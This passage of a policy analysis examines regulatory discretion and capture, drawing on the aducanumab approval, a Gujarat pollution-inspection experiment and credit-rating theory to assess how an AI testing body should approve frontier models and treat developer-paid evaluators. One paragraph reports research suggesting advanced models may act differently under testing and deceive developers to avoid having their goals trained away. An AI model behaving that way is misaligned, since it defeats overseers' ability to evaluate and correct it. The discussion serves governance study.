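### Aducanumab and the choice of standard

The FDA's most disputed recent approval, of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, depended on a choice of legal standard. Its manufacturer, Biogen, had tested the drug in two trials of the same design and stopped both in 2019 because an interim analysis predicted failure. A later analysis of fuller data found that patients on the high dose had declined more slowly in one trial but not in the other.

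In November 2020 the FDA asked a committee of outside experts whether the favorable trial could serve as primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no, one was uncertain and nobody said yes. The agency's statistical reviewer was also unconvinced. In June 2021 the FDA approved the drug anyway, and three committee members resigned.

Officials used a different route, accelerated approval, so they did not formally overrule the committee on the question it had answered. The law allows this route if a drug changes a measurable sign that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. Aducanumab clearly removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. The dispute was over whether removing it helped patients, and the FDA had not asked the committee to vote on that.

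The law required substantial evidence of effectiveness, but the officials could choose which kind of effect the evidence had to show, so the requirement did little to limit their discretion.

Staff of two U.S. House committees reported in 2022 that the FDA had worked unusually closely with Biogen and had failed to document some of their contacts. These findings fit capture by dependence or by shared outlook. But patient groups had also pressed hard for approval, and the officials may sincerely have thought that people with a fatal disease and few treatments would accept the uncertainty. In a later trial, a related drug, lecanemab, removed amyloid and modestly slowed patients' decline, which gives the officials' theory some support but doesn't show that they had enough evidence for it in 2021. Biogen gave up aducanumab in 2024, before finishing the follow-up trial that the FDA had required.

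The official went ahead despite the experts' advice. Because of that advice, though, the public knew within hours that the FDA had approved a drug its advisers would not support, and could ask why.

### The inspections experiment in Gujarat

The evidence so far mostly shows discretion going wrong, but an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how valuable it can be. The state's Pollution Control Board could close a polluting plant, cut off its utilities or make it install cleaner equipment. It had too few inspectors to visit every plant as often as the rules required, so its officials decided where to send them. They may have used this discretion to find the worst polluters or to spare favored plants.

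J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* describes the experiment, which covered 960 heavily polluting plants in three districts. Researchers randomly assigned 481 plants to receive extra inspections and left 479 as a comparison group. Each plant in the first group got one extra visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, for an average of about three. The board could not choose which of these plants received the extra visits, but its own teams, each with an engineer and a scientist, carried them out. An earlier experiment in Gujarat had instead studied auditors hired by the plants.

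*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that the program doubled the rate of inspection, but the plants' compliance with pollution limits improved only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the board chose. Officials had evidently been using their discretion, at least in part, to inspect the worst polluters.

The experiment both added inspections and took away the board's choice of where they went. To separate these effects, Duflo and colleagues built a statistical model of a board that gets a rough signal of each plant's pollution and sends inspectors where they will reduce it most. According to the model, half the plants got fewer than one of the board's chosen visits a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten. Visits the board chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number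 of random visits.

They also found that the board had poor information about pollution. These findings are compatible. Suppose 10 of 100 plants are very dirty, and the board's list of 20 suspects includes 6 of them. An inspector who visits plants at random finds a very dirty one 10% of the time, while one who works from the list finds one 30% of the time. But 14 of the 20 suspects are not very dirty, and the list misses 4 plants that are. Better monitoring would help a great deal, and Duflo and colleagues conclude that it would reduce emissions.

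The threefold advantage comes from simulations using a model that assumes the board wants to reduce pollution. If an official stayed away from a plant as a favor, the model would treat this as a judgment that the plant was clean. The finding about extreme violators does not depend on that assumption, because it compares what inspectors found on the two kinds of visit. In an earlier version of the paper, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) estimated that an average inspection in the treatment group cost plants about half as much as one in the comparison group, because it was less likely to reach an extreme polluter.

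The officials in this experiment also had discretion only over where to inspect, while the legal limits on emissions stayed the same for everyone. Others can check an official's choice of where to inspect against what they find there, but a decision about how much pollution is acceptable is harder to check.

### What carries over to a small AI testing body

The US government's testing centre deals with only a handful of developers, and nearly all of them are likely employers for a specialist in testing frontier models. A patent examiner who favours a few likely employers can still treat hundreds of other firms fairly. Recusing a testing specialist from decisions about one company would do little to prevent leniency, because patent examiners were lenient even toward firms that were only potential employers.

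The SEC study is somewhat reassuring about AI testing. Developers hire testers largely for their skill at finding dangerous flaws, so a tester who wants such a job has a reason to find them. An official who decides on releases may not have the same incentive, because a developer could value the official's contacts instead. Career incentives may therefore do less harm among testers than among the officials who act on their results. But nobody has studied this for AI, and a tester could still please a developer by leaving out a test, much as an SEC lawyer could please a firm by not bringing a case.

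Bias would also be very hard to detect from an official's record. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the lower estimate for patent examiners, a researcher would need about 440 decisions about favored firms and 440 about other firms. At 20 releases a year, that would take 44 years.

If two testers graded the same models separately, a difference in strictness would show up much sooner. If the American and British institutes were equally strict, the chance that either one would give the harsher grade in at least ten of twelve disagreements would be only about 4%. Both tested the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, but this comparison needs published grades. As with the bank supervisors, it would show that one was more lenient, but not which was right.

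Fees would be riskier for the centre than for the FDA. If five developers each voluntarily paid a fifth of the centre's $10 million budget, it would lose $2 million if one stopped paying, enough to employ five specialists at $400,000 each. A compulsory charge would remove that threat. Free computing power and help from a developer's engineers create the same dependence if the developer can withdraw them.

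Deadlines also work differently under the American framework. If the FDA misses its target date, the drug stays off the market, but under Executive Order 14409 a developer can release its model to trusted partners once the government's early access ends. An official who is still undecided then has in effect allowed that release, so a developer gains more from a slow review than a drug company does.

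The lesson from Gujarat needs the most adjustment. A body that reviews five developers can visit them all, so it doesn't have to choose among firms. But it has limited time with each model, so its testers have to choose which dangers to pursue. The experiment supports letting them follow their suspicions instead of working through a fixed list, even if their information is poor. It also supports reserving some tests for dangers chosen at random, because without the random inspections nobody would have known how well the board chose which firms to inspect.

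## Limits on the approving official

A legislature can narrow an official's discretion in many ways, and each corrects a different fault. A ban on later industry jobs, for example, doesn't help an official who depends on the developer's test results. Nor does a ceiling on measured risk stop an official from refusing a safe model out of spite. Every limit also has a drawback, usually that it delays or prevents the release of some safe models.

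### A fixed line when the tests are inaccurate

A fixed limit on measured risk corrects an official's bias toward approval. In the earlier yes-or-no example, a release has a benefit of 1, a catastrophe does 50 in harm, and the risk is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10%. An unbiased official approves releases with a risk of up to 2%, and one who counts only half the harm approves them up to 4%. The legislature can't see the true risk, but it can require a test and forbid approval when the result is above a set limit. Suppose the test result is always wrong by one percentage point and is equally likely to be too high or too low.

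With a line at 3%, the unbiased official loses nothing, because a model with a true risk below 2% never tests above 3%. The biased official can approve only models with a true risk of up to 2% when the test overstates the risk, and up to 4% when it understates it. His expected loss falls from 0.1 to 0.05.

With a line at 2%, the biased official can approve models only up to 1% when the test reads high, so he refuses good models between 1% and 2%. When it reads low, he approves bad models between 2% and 3%. Either mistake affects 10% of models, with an average loss of 0.25 per affected model, so his expected loss is 0.025. The unbiased official makes only the first mistake, so his expected loss is half that, 0.0125.

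| Expected loss | No line | Line at 3% | Line at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased official | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Unbiased official | 0 | 0 | 0.0125 |

Let q be the chance that the official is biased. The average loss is 0.05q with the 3% line and 0.025q + 0.0125(1 − q), or 0.0125 + 0.0125q, with the 2% line. These are equal when q is one third, and the 2% line is better when q is higher. The legislature could also choose a line in between. At q = 1/3 the best line is 2.5%, with an average loss of 0.0125, compared with about 0.017 for either of the others.

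The 3% line has no drawback here, so a legislature that knows how far off its test can be should adopt at least that line, even if it trusts the official. But if a developer can repeat the test in private until it reads low, the 3% line never stops a biased official, while the 2% line still stops him at 3%. Neither line hinders an unbiased official, so the 2% line is better against such a developer, however small the chance of bias.

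### What the line could measure

Nobody can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe to within one percentage point, so a statute has to use a proxy. Legislators have mostly used the computing power used to train the model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) explains why this works badly. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that reasons before answering and beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. It almost certainly used too little training compute to fall under SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed that year. Such models also improve when they get more time to think, which training compute doesn't measure. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether to count failed training runs or the compute used to generate training data, and developers could exploit those rules to stay just under the threshold.

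Compute is easier to defend as a way to choose which models to examine, though Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather choose companies, for example by their yearly spending on AI research. Any such rule will misclassify some cases. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) mentions letting technically knowledgeable regulators grant quick exemptions, which would reduce these errors by giving regulators back some discretion.

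Test scores measure the danger more directly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that will deploy a model only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Even at that limit, someone who rephrases a forbidden question 20 times has a 64% chance of getting an answer, if each attempt has an independent 5% chance of working. The developer also reserves the right to release a model when it expects the benefits to outweigh the risk identified by a benchmark.

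Test scores can also stop being useful within months. Once every new model gets nearly everything right, a test of dangerous skills can't tell a somewhat dangerous model from a very dangerous one. A threshold near the top of the scale would then bar every new model, including those with good safeguards. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that thresholds necessarily favor what people can measure, even when that covers only part of the risk.

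Models may also behave differently when someone is testing them. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite preliminary experiments suggesting that advanced models might deceive their developers to avoid having their goals trained away, and they note that researchers dispute whether these results predict behavior in ordinary use. If they do, the test will keep underestimating the risk, and repeating it won't help because the errors all go in the same direction.

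A legislature could instead define the harm. The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act (Office of Representative Trahan, *The Frontier Act*, 2026) covers a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. This sets the size of the harm but leaves open how likely it has to be, which the line in the example specified with a number.

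The most workable limits probably concern evidence. A statute could forbid approval while a required test is missing, while the developer withholds its failed runs, or while outside testers know of an unrepaired way past a safeguard against a listed danger. An official can check each of these conditions without estimating a probability. The last condition could be very strict, though, as Anthropic's objection to the Fable 5 order suggests.

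### Escalation instead of refusal

A reading above the line can lead to a second review instead of a refusal. Suppose that in the example the official must refer any model they want to approve that reads above 2% to a second reviewer, who is unbiased and finds the true risk. The unbiased official's loss falls from 0.0125 to zero. The biased official's loss falls from 0.025 to 0.0125, and the remaining loss comes from dangerous models with low readings, which never reach the reviewer. The unbiased official refers 5% of models and the biased one 20%, so escalation is worthwhile if each extra review adds less than 0.25 to the loss for the unbiased official, or less than 0.0625 for the biased one.

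This depends on the reviewer learning something new. One who rereads the developer's file will add delay and little else.

Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes a ladder of responses:

- For a narrow jailbreak, the developer would patch the model and monitor it.
- If the model gave moderate help to people misusing it, the developer would narrow access and keep better logs.
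- If users could bypass the safeguards on a high-risk capability, the agency would restrict the model temporarily.
- An acute threat to national security would lead to an emergency order and a classified review.

The agency would have 72 hours for an emergency review and 30 days for a full written decision. Rasser defends the 72-hour limit, even though developers spend months probing their own models, because the agency would only be checking one specific claim against results it already had from its routine review before release. That requires a permanent staff, and he cites an estimate of $84 million a year to equip the government's testing centre properly.

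With a ladder of responses, the official still has to choose which one to use. Anthropic thought Amazon's technique was a narrow jailbreak, and the government thought it was much worse, so the ladder would not have settled their dispute. It would have made a wrong decision less harmful, because there would have been a milder option than cutting off every foreign user.

### A second signature

Requiring a second body's consent guards against the capture of one office. If two officials must both approve, the stricter one decides. Suppose each has an independent one-in-three chance of the bias in the example. The chance that both are biased is one in nine, so the average loss falls from 0.033 with one official to 0.011 with two.

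That gain disappears if the officials read the same file and hope for jobs at the same companies, because their biases will then tend to coincide. The second official can also be too cautious. If the second official counts the harm double, they approve only up to 1%, and the pair then lose 0.025 even if the first official is unbiased. Garfagnini and colleagues found that an expert whose approval needs someone else's agreement has less reason to be careful.

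Executive Order 14409, as printed in the Federal Register, requires the director of the National Security Agency to consult several officials before designating a model, but none of them can block the decision.

### Separating the testers from the official

An official who both runs the tests and makes the decision can choose an easy test or hide a bad result. If separate testers keep their own record, the developer has to win over both them and the official. But testers with no say in the decision may work less hard, for the reasons Aghion and Tirole gave, and the official may not fully understand tests he didn't run.

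The United States had this separation in 2026, but it gave outsiders little protection because the Commerce Department's centre had stopped publishing its results. Rasser argues that if an agency can test but not act, the government resorts to unsuitable emergency powers, and that an agency with the power to act but no credible tests will impose remedies that no finding supports.

The testers also need computers to run the models. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that is critical of the industry, warns that they will probably rent them from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which sell products that need the same oversight. Rasser's agency would have its own classified computing facility, which would avoid this conflict of interest at some expense.

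### Published reasons

Favors and weak arguments are easier to spot when officials publish their reasons. The Commerce Department's letter about Fable 5 was secret until Bloomberg printed it on 16 June. Once it was public, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* pointed out that Commerce had cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but had restricted foreigners of every nationality. Commerce had also not explained what military-intelligence use the models made possible. If officials had known the letter would become public, they might have narrowed the order or defended it better.

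The end of the episode was just as obscure. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) objects that the two sides settled through private letters, so other developers still don't know what triggered the order or what satisfied the government. It warns that companies may share less about vulnerabilities if sharing leads to recalls.

The main drawback of requiring officials to give reasons is that a full explanation of how a model is dangerous may help attackers. Rasser therefore proposes that the agency issue unclassified findings alongside a classified assessment. Officials may also write reasons too vague to check. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that some rules, including European ones, already require developers to explain in their model reports why they are going ahead with a deployment. An official could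 copy that explanation, so a statute should require the official to state which of the developer's claims someone other than the developer has verified.

### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period delays an official's move into the industry he oversaw, which makes a promised job less valuable to him. In the earlier bribery example, the official valued a disguised favor at 40% of its cost, and the principal spent an average of 4 per review to keep him honest. If a cooling-off rule cuts the favor's value to 20% of its cost, she spends an average of 2.

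But the rule may drive away skilled people. Suppose the official who takes the job under the new rule finds 40% of serious flaws instead of 50%. An extra 2% of reviews then end in the release of a flawed model. At 300 units of harm each, that adds an average of 6 units of harm per review, which is more than the principal was spending on honesty. The AI Now Institute likewise says that closing the "revolving door" can prevent agencies from hiring the best people, especially in fast-moving technical fields. It also describes why agencies try to close it. Scott Gottlieb joined Pfizer's board within four months of announcing his resignation as head of the FDA, where he had promoted the development of a class of drugs that Pfizer makes. This doesn't show that he did Pfizer a favor, but a waiting period would have made the suspicion less reasonable.

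The evidence on patent examiners and SEC lawyers suggests applying the longest periods to officials who decide on releases and shorter ones, or none, to testers, whose future employers may want them to be good at finding flaws.

Clear rules could also protect people who come from industry. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, Collin Burns had given up his Anthropic equity and moved across the country to run the Commerce Department's centre. He lost the job after four days, amid White House concern about his ties to the company. If a statute had specified which ties were disqualifying and how to cut them, he would have known beforehand whether he could serve.

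### Approvals that come in stages or expire

A staged approval limits the damage while the official still knows little, but a first stage without a catastrophe is only weak evidence that a full release would be safe. If a full release carries a 4% risk of catastrophe and the first stage carries a tenth of that, the first stage will pass without one 99.6% of the time. Warning signs are more common than catastrophes, so the first stage is more likely to reveal them. Amazon's researchers reported their technique within about three days of Fable 5's launch, so a first stage that included skilled attackers might have found it before the public had the model.

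Officials who decide who gets early access can grant it as a favor. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted testing but objected to "the government picking the customers", according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*.

An approval that expires after six months, for example, requires the official to review the model again with newer evidence. But the developer then needs the official's goodwill twice a year, which creates more opportunities for favors and pressure. Businesses that build on the model also have to plan for the possibility that it will become unavailable.

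Rasser would make restrictions expire instead. An order against a model would lapse unless the government produced an independently validated finding by the deadline. If the official did nothing, the model would return to use instead of being withdrawn as it would be under an expiring approval. A developer could stall until the order lapsed, since it holds much of the evidence the government needs. The statute could pause the deadline while the developer's answers are overdue.

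### Why court review favors the developer

Courts can correct decisions that go beyond the statute or ignore the evidence, but they hear mostly from developers. A developer denied approval loses sales and can sue. People who fear a wrongful approval usually share a general risk with everybody else, and federal courts hear only plaintiffs with a concrete injury of their own. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a challenge by anti-abortion doctors to FDA decisions that had widened access to the drug mifepristone, because the doctors could not show that the decisions injured them. Victims of a catastrophe would have an injury, but they would be too late to stop the release, and federal law largely shields the government from paying damages for officials' discretionary judgments. If models can be released unless an official intervenes, a wrongful approval may be only a failure to act,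 which courts are especially reluctant to review.

The prospect of a lawsuit after a refusal can make an unbiased official lean toward approval. If he counts the lawsuit as a harm of 0.5, he will approve any model worth more than −0.5, which means any model with a risk below 3%. The expected loss is 0.025, the same as for the biased official with a line at 2%. Congress could let outsiders challenge approvals, but rivals would use such suits to delay each other. A right to appeal approvals would be harder to abuse if it belonged to a public advocate inside the agency.

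Even the developer had limited grounds to sue in the Fable 5 case. The U.S. Code exempts most export-control functions from the judicial-review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing an agency. A challenger therefore needs a harder argument, such as that the order had no legal basis at all. Legion LegalTech, a Californian customer of Anthropic with developers in Canada, argued this in a suit filed on 23 June. Anthropic did not join the suit. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reports that the company referred to an earlier statement thanking the administration for its "ongoing partnership". A company that needs the same officials' cooperation for its next model has good reason to negotiate rather than sue.

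A temporary license requirement may end before a court rules on it. Commerce imposed and withdrew its requirement within eighteen days, and Legion's suit was a week old when the controls ended. Just Security predicted that courts would immediately frustrate any mandatory permit system without plausible support in a statute, which may be right for a permanent system.

### Loper Bright and the meaning of the statute

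From 1984, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law under *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges now interpret such laws themselves. They still give agencies more latitude on facts and policy. An official's finding that a model can write working cyberattacks would therefore carry weight in court, but his view of what Congress meant by "unacceptable risk" might not. If the statute doesn't define the phrase, a judge could decide whether to weight a catastrophe at 50 or 500, though a court might also conclude that Congress left that judgment to the agency.

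The Supreme Court has separately required clear authorization from Congress before an agency settles a question of vast economic and political significance. It is doubtful that today's export laws meet that test for AI models. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the legal framework behind the Fable 5 order plausible on its face. The Harvard Law Review essay calls it a considerable stretch to say that Anthropic "releases" its technology by answering a prompt, because the user never sees the model's weights or source code.

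The AI Now Institute proposes that Congress expressly authorize a new agency to interpret ambiguities in its own statute and resolve major questions under it. Courts would generally have to respect that authority unless they found that Congress had given away too much of its own power. But a clause broad enough to survive litigation would also give a biased official control over what the law means. Congress could limit that control by listing the dangers and setting the acceptable level of risk itself, while giving the agency broad discretion over which tests to run and how to update them.

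### Arbitrary refusals

Several of these limits make approval harder but don't help a developer when an official refuses its safe model for bad reasons. The most drastic American decision of 2026 was a restriction, imposed by an order that Rozenshtein calls a "standardless export letter". He reports the government's side as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a serious jailbreak and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. But the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities, and the Pentagon was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, so outsiders had reason to wonder whether another developer would have received the same letter.

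Rasser says his argument doesn't depend on retaliation. He sees capture in the fact that a competitor's chief executive complained privately to a cabinet secretary and officials acted without independent validation. But the competitor, Amazon, is also a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so its interest in the outcome is unclear.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants the government to be able to block a release after outside assessment, but only over cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that speeds up the other three. He also wants safeguards against favoritism and arbitrary decisions. Rasser would put the burden of proof on the government.

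A fixed line can also limit an official who refuses too much. In the example, a model with a measured risk below 1% has a true risk of at most 2%, so requiring the official to approve it never leads to a wrongful approval. This requirement would halve the loss from an official who refuses everything, from 0.1 to 0.05, just as the 3% line does for an official who approves too much. The official would keep discretion over models with a measured risk between 1% and 3%.

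The duty to approve is the more dangerous of the two rules because it relies on the test covering everything that could go wrong. A model might pass every cyber test and still help someone make a pathogen. A legislature that adopts such a duty should therefore let the official refuse over a danger the tests missed, provided that he names the danger in writing and has someone else confirm it. If that person can't confirm it by a fixed date, the official should lose the power to refuse.

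## How payment by the developer changes the analysis

The limits described so far depend on accurate test results. We have assumed that a developer might hide or repeat a test, but that the people who ran it would report what they found. An evaluator that depends on the developer may leave out an adverse finding. Even an unbiased official will then approve a dangerous model, because everything in the file indicates that it is safe.

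### Four levers

A developer can influence an outside evaluator in four ways:

- **Choice.** It can hire an evaluator that it expects to be lenient, or sound out several and drop the strict ones.
- **Fee.** A small fee limits how much the evaluator can test, and a large one makes the client worth keeping.
- **Renewal.** It decides after seeing the report whether to hire the evaluator again.
- **Access.** It decides which version of the model the evaluator sees, for how long, with which internal records, and often what the evaluator may publish.

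A developer can pay for a review without choosing the reviewer. When Britain's Financial Conduct Authority wants an independent review of a financial firm, the firm always pays, but either the authority or the firm may appoint the reviewer, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026).

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors by who controls them. The lowest grade is self-review, followed by review by a second team under the same managers, and then by a separate organization that the audited company pays. Most outside audits of algorithms today fall into this third grade. The top grade is an auditor that someone other than the company appoints and pays, with access rights it can enforce. The scale is useful, but it combines several factors, including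 who appoints the auditor, who pays it and whether it can enforce its access. A reviewer whom the regulator picks and the firm pays therefore falls between the top two grades, as does one whom a charity pays but the developer can lock out.

### Why an unpaid evaluator can still depend on the developer

Organizations that assess frontier AI models are funded by a mix of donations and payments from developers, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. An evaluator funded only by donations still depends on the developer for access to the model. Kalkar and colleagues note that outside evaluations are usually invited or commissioned by the developer, which controls the terms in either case. They cite reports of developers withholding details of their models and demanding results in very little time.

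*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that researchers who probe models without an invitation risk losing their access or facing legal threats. They can test a model once it is released to the public, but by then the official has already decided whether to approve it.

An evaluator that developers do not pay can also lose money if it loses access to their models. Its donors fund it to test the newest models, and its staff joined to work on them, so both may soon leave if no leading developer gives it access. An evaluator funded by grants therefore still depends on developers' goodwill, even though it does not depend on their fees.

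### When it pays to suppress a finding

Suppose an evaluator has found a serious flaw and must decide whether to tell the official. If it does, there is a chance *r* that it loses the developer as a client, and the client is worth *V* in future profits. If it suppresses the finding, there is a chance *q* that someone exposes this later, which would cost it *R*. An evaluator that cares only about money will suppress the finding when

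r × V > q × R.

If r is 0.5, V is $10 million and q is 0.05, honesty costs the evaluator $5 million on average, so it will be honest only if R is above $100 million. A small evaluator may not have that much to lose. A fine of $200 million would bankrupt it, but would deter it no more than a fine equal to everything it owns.

An evaluator who suppresses a finding is unlikely to be exposed, because suppressed findings are discovered mainly when something goes wrong. A dangerous model may run for years without a catastrophe, and even after one, an investigator would have to show that the evaluator knew about the flaw and hadn't just missed it.

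Other clients might keep the evaluator honest, since it could lose all of them in a scandal. With n equally valuable clients, R is n × V, so V drops out of the inequality and honesty is more profitable only if n is above r/q, which is 10 in this example. That could work in a trade where each evaluator has hundreds of clients. For an evaluator with five frontier developers as clients, the chance of exposure would have to be above 10% for honesty to be more profitable. The other developers might also stay after a scandal, because they too may prefer a lenient evaluator. They would have to leave if officials stopped accepting its reports.

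Renewal affects r, and the fee affects V. For an unpaid evaluator, V is the value of continued access. If a fee is compulsory and the developer can neither withhold nor redirect it, as with the fee drug companies pay the FDA, r stays close to zero.

In the earlier bribery example, a disguised favor lost 60% of its value before it reached the official. A contract for next year's evaluation is legal and needs no disguise, so it is a cheaper way for the developer to buy the evaluator's silence.

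Many evaluators would report the flaw anyway, from conviction or professional pride. The developer might even want them to find it, so that it can fix the flaw before the public learns of it. But an evaluator can tell the developer privately, and the inequality concerns what the evaluator tells the official. Conviction is also a weaker protection if the developer chooses the evaluator, because the developer can stop hiring evaluators who have it.

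### What the theory of credit ratings adds

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010; final version in The Journal of Finance, 2012) found a similar condition in *The Credit Ratings Game* for credit rating agencies, which are paid by companies to grade the bonds and other investments those companies issue. In their model, half of all investments are good and never default. The agency posts its fee, gets an imperfect signal about the investment and shows the issuer its proposed rating. The issuer pays only if it chooses to publish the rating, and it never publishes a bad one.

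An honest bad rating therefore always costs the agency its fee, as if r were 1. If the agency gives a good rating against its own signal and the investment defaults, investors discover the lie and ignore the agency from then on. The agency inflates its ratings when the fee exceeds the reputational loss it expects, and otherwise tells the truth. Bolton and colleagues call the assumption that investors can always recognize a lie after a default "somewhat extreme", and it would be even more so for AI models.

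Some investors in the model recognize inflated ratings, while others trust every rating. The agency can charge more for an inflated rating when there are more trusting investors, so inflation is more likely in a boom, when more investors are trusting. If a single agency inflates, the market does worse than it would with no ratings, because trusting investors buy too much of a bad investment. An official who accepts every favorable report is like a trusting investor. He makes a favorable report more valuable to the developer, so the developer will pay more for one.

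Competition between rating agencies doesn't necessarily help. Two ratings could give investors more information than one, but the issuer can choose to buy only the more favorable rating, and Bolton and colleagues find that two agencies often serve the market worse than a monopoly. They also find that agencies inflate ratings more for issuers that bring them a lot of business or come back regularly, and every frontier developer would be that kind of client.

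If issuers had to pay before they saw the rating, the agencies in the model would have no reason to inflate it. Issuers could still shop around, so Bolton and colleagues would also require agencies to disclose every rating. They warn that an agency paid in advance may work less carefully. Advance payment has another problem for AI, because an evaluator that has received this year's fee can still worry about next year's contract.

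### Shopping among honest evaluators

Developers can get misleading results even if no evaluator biases a report. *Ratings shopping and asset complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models a market in which every agency gives an unbiased forecast, but the issuer can collect several and disclose only the most favorable. Shopping is hardly worthwhile for simple assets, since the forecasts are nearly the same, but it becomes worthwhile for complex assets, where forecasts differ more. Skreta and Veldkamp use this to explain why ratings became inflated only in the years before the financial crisis, although issuers had been paying for them since the 1970s.

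Suppose a model's true risk is 3%, and every evaluator's estimate is one percentage point too high or too low, with equal probability. A developer that commissions two estimates and submits the lower one will report 2% three times out of four and 4% otherwise, an average of 2.5%. If it commissions five and submits the lowest, the average falls to about 2.1%. If the estimates were wrong by only a tenth of a percentage point, the lower of two would average 2.95%, and the developer would have little reason to pay for a second estimate.

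Evaluators of frontier AI models don't have settled methods, so their results probably differ a good deal. A developer that chooses its own evaluator can therefore strongly influence the result even if every evaluator is honest, and fines for dishonesty would not prevent this. For the same reason, letting developers pay for evaluations could do little harm for years and then do more as models become harder to assess.

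### What a pass tells the official

Suppose that 20 out of 100 models are dangerous. An honest evaluator flags 80% of the dangerous models and 5% of the safe ones. The rest get a *pass*, a report with no adverse finding. The official therefore sees 80 passes, 4 for dangerous models and 76 for safe ones, so a model that passes has a 5% chance of being dangerous.

Now suppose evaluators suppress half of their adverse findings. Of the 16 dangerous models they caught, 8 now pass, as do 2 of the 4 safe models they flagged by mistake. The official sees 90 passes, 12 of them for dangerous models. A model that passes now has a 13.3% chance of being dangerous, although the reports look the same.

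Suppose the right standard is to approve a model if the chance that it is dangerous is below 10%. This is the break-even point if releasing a safe model brings a benefit of 1 and releasing a dangerous one does harm of 9. An unbiased official who knows how often evaluators suppress findings will approve a model that passes in the honest case, but refuse it in the case where evaluators suppress some findings. An official biased toward developers, who approves anything below 20%, will approve the model in both cases, and so will an official required by statute to accept any pass.

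| Net benefit per 100 models | Honest evaluators | Half of adverse findings suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased official who knows about the suppression | 40 | 0 |
| Unbiased official who doesn't know | 40 | −30 |
| Official who approves below 20% | 40 | −30 |
| Rule that accepts any pass | 40 | −30 |

When evaluators are honest, it makes no difference who decides, because the test separates the models so well that the biased and unbiased officials agree on every case. When evaluators suppress findings, the unbiased official is worth 30 more than the rule if he knows about the suppression. If he doesn't know, he does exactly as much damage as the biased official.

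The official turns away 78 safe models to stop 12 dangerous ones, and the public loses the gain of 40 it would have had with honest evaluators. Developers with safe models also lose because they can't prove that their pass is genuine, so they have their own reason to want evaluators that officials believe.

The unbiased official should stop relying on passes once evaluators suppress more than two-sevenths (about 29%) of their adverse findings, because the chance of danger after a pass then exceeds 10%. If evaluators could agree to stay just below that level, he would keep accepting their passes, and the public would gain almost nothing from the reviews. But each evaluator gets the full benefit of suppressing its own findings and bears only part of the damage to all evaluators' credibility, so they may well exceed it.

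One model in five is dangerous, so without a test, an official who approves models with less than a 20% chance of being dangerous is undecided. Any pass that carries some information lowers that chance and leads him to approve, even if evaluators suppress nine findings in ten.

### Discretion to discount a pass

A legislature can't write the suppression rate into a statute because it doesn't know the rate, which may differ between evaluators and change from one contract to the next. Suppose it thinks evaluators are equally likely to be honest or to suppress half their findings. A rule that accepts every pass gains 5 per 100 models on average, and a rule that accepts none gains 0. An unbiased official who can tell the two situations apart gains 20. An official who approves below 20% gains only 5, the same as the rule that accepts every pass, because he approves in both situations.

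Payment by the developer therefore strengthens the case for letting an official discount a passing result, though not if the official favors the developer, who is then harder to trust with that decision. In the basic model, the legislature gave up control in return for the official's knowledge of the AI system. Here the useful knowledge is about the evaluator, such as how it got the contract, what it was not allowed to see, and whether an earlier evaluator withdrew. An official who favors the developer has little reason to ask about these things.

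A law could let an official refuse a model that passed evaluation, but forbid him to approve a flagged model until the developer fixes the flaw or a second evaluator finds that the flag was a mistake. In the example, flagged models are dangerous 80% of the time whether or not evaluators suppress some findings. The law would constrain even an official so biased that he would approve a model despite that risk.

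Payment by the developer also gives more power to an official who wants to refuse. He can call any evaluation suspect if the developer paid for it, and if he rejects every pass when evaluators are honest, the public loses 40 per 100 models. It would be better for him to order another test first. An honest evaluator that repeated the original method on the 90 models that passed would catch the 8 dangerous ones whose flaws had been suppressed. The chance that a model with two passes is dangerous would then return to 5%. If the second evaluator's mistakes were independent of the first's, it would also catch most of the 4 that slipped through, and the chance would fall to about 3%.

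It is easier to pay an evaluator independently than to ensure that it doesn't make the same mistakes as the developer. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* notes that an auditor that uses the same underlying AI model as the system it audits probably has the same blind spots. An evaluator can therefore be free of all four levers and still miss what the developer missed.

### A simulated market with a paid evaluator

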